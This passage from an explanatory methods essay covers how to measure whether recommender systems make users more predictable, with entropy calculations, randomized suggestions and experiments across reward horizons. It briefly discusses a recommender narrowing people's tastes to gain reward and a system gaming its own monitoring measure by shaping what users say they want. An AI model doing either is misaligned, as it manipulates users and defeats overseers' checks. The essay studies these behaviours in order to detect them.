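| She now strongly prefers sport | Rises once the app adapts | 10% | 1.36 bits |

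Companies already know how to measure lasting changes in their users. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes experiments on "ads blindness", the tendency of people who use Google search to become less inclined to click on ads. The researchers separated this change from the immediate effect of showing different ads, and found that it depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on before. Google then halved the ad load on its mobile search pages. A similar approach could measure how varied people's choices are.

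### Calculating the effect

Suppose everyone starts by choosing equally often among the four types on the standard menu, so each person's choices have 2 bits of entropy. Six months later, people in the control group pick their favourite type 40% of the time and each of the others 20%, which gives 1.92 bits. People in the treated group pick their favourite 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, which gives 1.36 bits.

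Entropy in the treated group has fallen by 0.64 bits, but judging by the control group, 0.08 bits of this would have happened anyway. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups at the end, which is 0.57 bits when calculated from unrounded figures. Researchers should calculate each person's entropy separately and then average the results. If they pooled everyone's choices, differences between people's favourites could hide how predictable each person had become.

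The fall in the control group could have many innocent causes, such as people discovering what they like, settling into a routine or getting used to the menu. Random assignment controls for these causes if they affect both groups equally. But the treated group's recommender may also have helped people discover what they like sooner. The 0.57 bits would then be a real effect of the system, and probably a welcome one, like Clara's discovery of the quickest bridge. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they think of their new habits and see whether they still try other things when they have a good reason to.

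The effect may also wear off. Researchers can check by moving everyone to the same recommender at the end of the experiment and continuing to show them the standard menu. If the gap closes within a week, the treated group was probably just reacting to what it had seen recently.

People leaving the app can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose half the treated group have 2 bits of entropy, the other half have 1 bit, and the more varied half leaves. The average among those who remain falls from 1.5 bits to 1 bit, although nobody has changed. Researchers should therefore keep showing the standard menu to everyone they assigned, including people who have left, and may have to pay them to respond.

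### Testing whether people follow suggestions

A standard menu can fail to reveal the effect in a user who has learned to follow an app's suggestions, like the obedient person with the four buttons. When the menu comes without a suggestion, her choices may be as varied as they ever were.

The app's ordinary records don't show whether its suggestions influence her choices. Suppose it suggests each of four types equally often, and she picks the suggested type 85% of the time and each of the other three 5% of the time. Her choices then share 1.15 bits of information with the suggestions. She may be following the suggestions, or the app may be accurately predicting what she already wants.

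Researchers can find out by replacing a small share of the suggestions with random ones. If the app was only guessing well, she will pick the randomly suggested type about 25% of the time, and her responsiveness is 0. If she was following the app's suggestions, she will still pick it 85% of the time, and her responsiveness is 1.15 bits. Researchers can then compare responsiveness between the treated and control groups, as they do with entropy.

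Responsiveness that is low when measured in bits can still matter a great deal to a company. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes a measure of how far a firm can change people's behaviour by changing its system, and applies it to an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an ad from the second slot to the first raised its clicks by 0.0048 per showing, from a base of about 0.0233, which is an increase of 21%. But if the ad appeared in each slot half the time, whether a person clicked would give only about 0.0002 bits of information about which slot the ad was in, because few people click in either case.

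### Estimating entropy from short records

So far, the calculations have assumed that researchers know the exact probability of each choice. In practice, they estimate it from a limited number of choices, and short records make people look more regular than they are. If someone picks at random among four types, the entropy calculated from ten choices averages 1.75 bits instead of 2, because the counts come out uneven by chance.

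A standard correction, which *Bias Analysis in Entropy Estimation* credits to Miller, adds back approximately the missing amount:

Correction = (K − 1) / (2n ln 2)

K is the number of options and n is the number of recorded choices. For four options and ten choices, the correction is 0.22 bits, which brings the average estimate to 1.97 bits. More elaborate corrections can reduce the bias further, but at some point they make the estimates vary more, so researchers have to balance the two kinds of error.

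The bias has little effect on the comparison between groups if everyone's record is equally long. With ten choices per person, the uncorrected estimates in the worked example would average 1.67 bits for the control group and 1.10 for the treated group. Both are about 0.25 bits too low, so the difference is still 0.57 bits. But if each person made forty choices in the control group and ten in the treated group, the apparent effect would be about 0.76 bits. A recommender that changes how much people use an app can easily create such a difference in record length in the app's own data, so everyone should get the same number of standard menus.

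Estimates of responsiveness are biased upward. A user who ignores 100 random suggestions will appear, on average, to have about 0.06 bits of responsiveness, because some of her choices will match the suggestions by chance. Researchers can estimate this bias by shuffling the suggestions and repeating the calculation.

The order of choices also matters. Someone who rotates through cooking, sport, news and music has 2 bits of entropy if we count only how often she picks each type, but anyone who knows her last choice can predict her next one. The entropy rate accounts for order by measuring the uncertainty that remains about each choice once the earlier ones are known.

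Vegetabile and Molet (2017), in *Estimating the Entropy Rate of Finite Markov Chains*, compare three ways to estimate the entropy rate in studies of behaviour. Two of them estimate how likely each choice is to follow another. These work on reasonably short records, but researchers must decide in advance how many earlier choices matter. With four options, they must estimate 12 probabilities if only the last choice matters and 192 if the last three do. The third method, based on data compression, uses repeated sequences of any length but is biased on short records. Vegetabile and Molet recommend using the methods together, and they estimate the margin of error by repeating the estimate on many simulated records (bootstrapping).

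The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. If entropy estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits across people, researchers would need roughly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 bits, about the size of the one in the Spotify experiment. For an effect of 0.57 bits, they would need fewer than twenty per group.

### From entropy to a limit on prediction

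Companies usually care about how often a prediction is right, and entropy puts a limit on this. If N is the number of options, S is the entropy and Π is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, a result called Fano's inequality gives:

S ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

The largest Π that satisfies this is an upper limit on accuracy. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), Song and colleagues applied this method to records of people's movements and found that the movements could be up to 93% predictable.

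In the worked example, the ceilings are 40% for the control group and 70% for the treated group, exactly the accuracy achieved by always predicting each person's favourite. But the ceiling can also be far too high. Suppose a user picks at random between cooking and sport, with equal probability, and never picks news or music. Nobody can predict her choices more than 50% of the time, but with an entropy of 1 bit and four options, the ceiling is 81%. If the app has 10,000 videos and she picks at random between the same two, the ceiling rises to 95%, even though she is no easier to predict.

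Xu, Ding and Li (2026), in *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*, point out that the ceiling depends on how many items researchers count as options and tends to be too high for people who are hard to predict. They propose using 2^−S instead, which gives 50% for the user with two favourites, however many videos the app has. Across real datasets, rankings by their estimate agreed well with rankings by the best accuracy recommenders had achieved, with a rank correlation of up to 0.914.

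Their estimate is a lower bound, so it can be too low. It gives 39% for the treated group, although predicting each person's favourite is right 70% of the time. With only four options, researchers can simply report how often the best prediction is right. The two limits are more useful for large catalogues, where most people never choose most items.

### Do outcomes still depend on what people want?

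A person's choices can become more regular while she still gets what she wants, so it is worth measuring separately whether she gets it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a measure called the satisfaction floor, which can be computed from a system's usage logs. It is a lower bound on goal revelation, the information that events carry about people's goals. The researchers suggest using it to monitor how much power people retain over what a deployed system does for them.

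Researchers divide the logs into windows, such as single sessions, and list the N goals that people might have. They then calculate two averages. The efficacy, P, is the share of windows in which people attain the goal they were pursuing. The specificity, K, is the average number of listed goals that each window satisfies, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. An outcome would therefore satisfy a randomly chosen goal with probability q = K/N. The floor is:

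P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − q)]

If outcomes satisfy people's own goals much more often than they would satisfy randomly chosen goals, the outcomes must depend on what people want. The table gives some values for four goals.

| How often people attain their goal | Average number of goals satisfied | Floor, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.37 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 1 | 0 |
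| 0% | 1 | 0.42 |

In the third row, people succeed as often as in the second, but the outcomes satisfy half of all the goals anyway, so success is weaker evidence that the system responds to what people want. In the last row, the system always gives people something they didn't want. Those outcomes also depend on people's goals, so the floor is above zero. A high value is therefore good only if P is greater than q.

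The theorem assumes that all the goals are equally common. This matters a great deal if a system narrows what people want. Suppose an app always shows cooking, whatever the user wants. If she wants each of the four types equally often, P is 25% and the floor is 0. If her tastes then narrow until she wants cooking 70% of the time, P rises to 70% and the formula gives 0.64 bits, even though the outcome never changes and so carries no information about what she wants. Researchers can avoid this mistake by giving each goal equal weight. The app always satisfies one goal and never the other three, so P goes back to 25% and the floor to 0.

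The method also requires knowing which goal each person was pursuing. A program can check whether a session ended with a flight booked, but researchers may have to ask the user whether she wanted to book one. The theorem also assumes that her goal stays the same throughout a window and that the log contains everything relevant about the situation. The results depend on which goals are on the list. Because the floor is only a lower bound, a fall in its value doesn't prove that people have lost power.

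Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system to raise the floor, because a system rewarded on its own measurement would corrupt that measurement. For example, an app could raise its score by influencing what people say they want.

### Who can get the data?

A company could run the whole experiment on its own users, but outside researchers depend on the data companies let them see. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how access became harder to get after Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research access in 2023 and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later.

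The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, and Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which would include most of what researchers need to measure predictability, such as what each person saw and chose. The European Commission (2025) explains that applicants under Article 40(4) must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or how well companies reduce them, and publish their results free of charge. The law does not list predictability as a systemic risk, so researchers would probably have to connect it to a listed risk, such as harm to mental well-being, minors or elections.

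Access through this route has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national authorities had received 49 applications by 19 May. In September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which includes notes on a conference talk, reported that the authorities had not approved any. Earlier that month, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported that AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google. These accounts conflict, unless AlgorithmWatch had applied but not yet received any data.

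The law will soon cover at least part of ChatGPT, which the Commission designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The extra duties apply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unclear whether these duties extend to ordinary conversations that involve no web search. Those conversations may be where an assistant most influences people's habits.

Even full access to a company's records would not give researchers random assignment. Bruns notes that researchers have asked for data from companies' own A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a service. These data would provide random assignment, but the tests may be short and are unlikely to include a standard menu or random suggestions.

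Researchers can also run experiments without the company's help. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how a browser extension can read and reorder a person's feed before she sees it. The main limitation is that researchers have little access to the wider pool of posts the platform chose from. *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018) used an extension to switch the suggestions on people's new-tab pages in blocks of five days. An extension could also insert the standard menu, though it couldn't change how the platform trains its recommender.

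### What would point to an incentive?

An effect of 0.57 bits would show that a recommender had made people more regular, but not that it had gained anything by doing so. To investigate whether it had, researchers could train several versions of the recommender that differ only in how far ahead they count rewards, and randomly assign people to them. The table gives invented results for two possible outcomes, in bits of entropy lost relative to the control group.

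| Version trained for | If narrowing is only a side effect | If training also rewards it |
|---|---|---|
| The next choice | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The next 10 choices | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| The next 30 choices | 0.30 | 0.57 |

In the last column, 0.30 bits of the effect appear even when training doesn't reward the system for what people do later, so a feedback loop could explain that part. The other 0.27 bits appear only with that reward.

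This pattern would still not prove that the system gained from predictability itself. A recommender trained over a longer horizon might narrow people's tastes because people with narrow tastes visit more often. Researchers should therefore also vary how much the system gains from regular behaviour. For example, they could change the number of slots, since the app in the earlier example gained from narrower tastes with one slot but not with three. If predictability is the reason, the gap between the short-horizon and long-horizon versions should be large with one slot and close to zero with three.

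Researchers could also explicitly reward the system when people make predictable choices, and increase the weight of that reward. If people became more predictable as the weight increased, this would show that the system can act on such an incentive. It would not show that an ordinary reward for clicks or viewing time creates the incentive, so the experiment would still need versions trained on the reward the company uses.

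Finding the same result at every horizon would be weak evidence of safety. The system may not be capable enough to plan over thirty choices, or six months may be too short for habits to form. Developers may also have kept the earlier versions that did best in week-long tests, and this selection can act like a longer horizon. Researchers could test for this by comparing versions chosen for their results over several weeks with versions chosen for their results on the first day.

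These experiments also raise an ethical problem, because some participants would use a system that its designers expect to narrow their habits. Participants should give informed consent, but people who know that a study is about predictability may deliberately vary their choices. Researchers could tell everyone that the study concerns how recommendations affect habits without revealing who is in which group. Both groups would then deliberately vary their choices about equally often, though this could still hide part of the effect.
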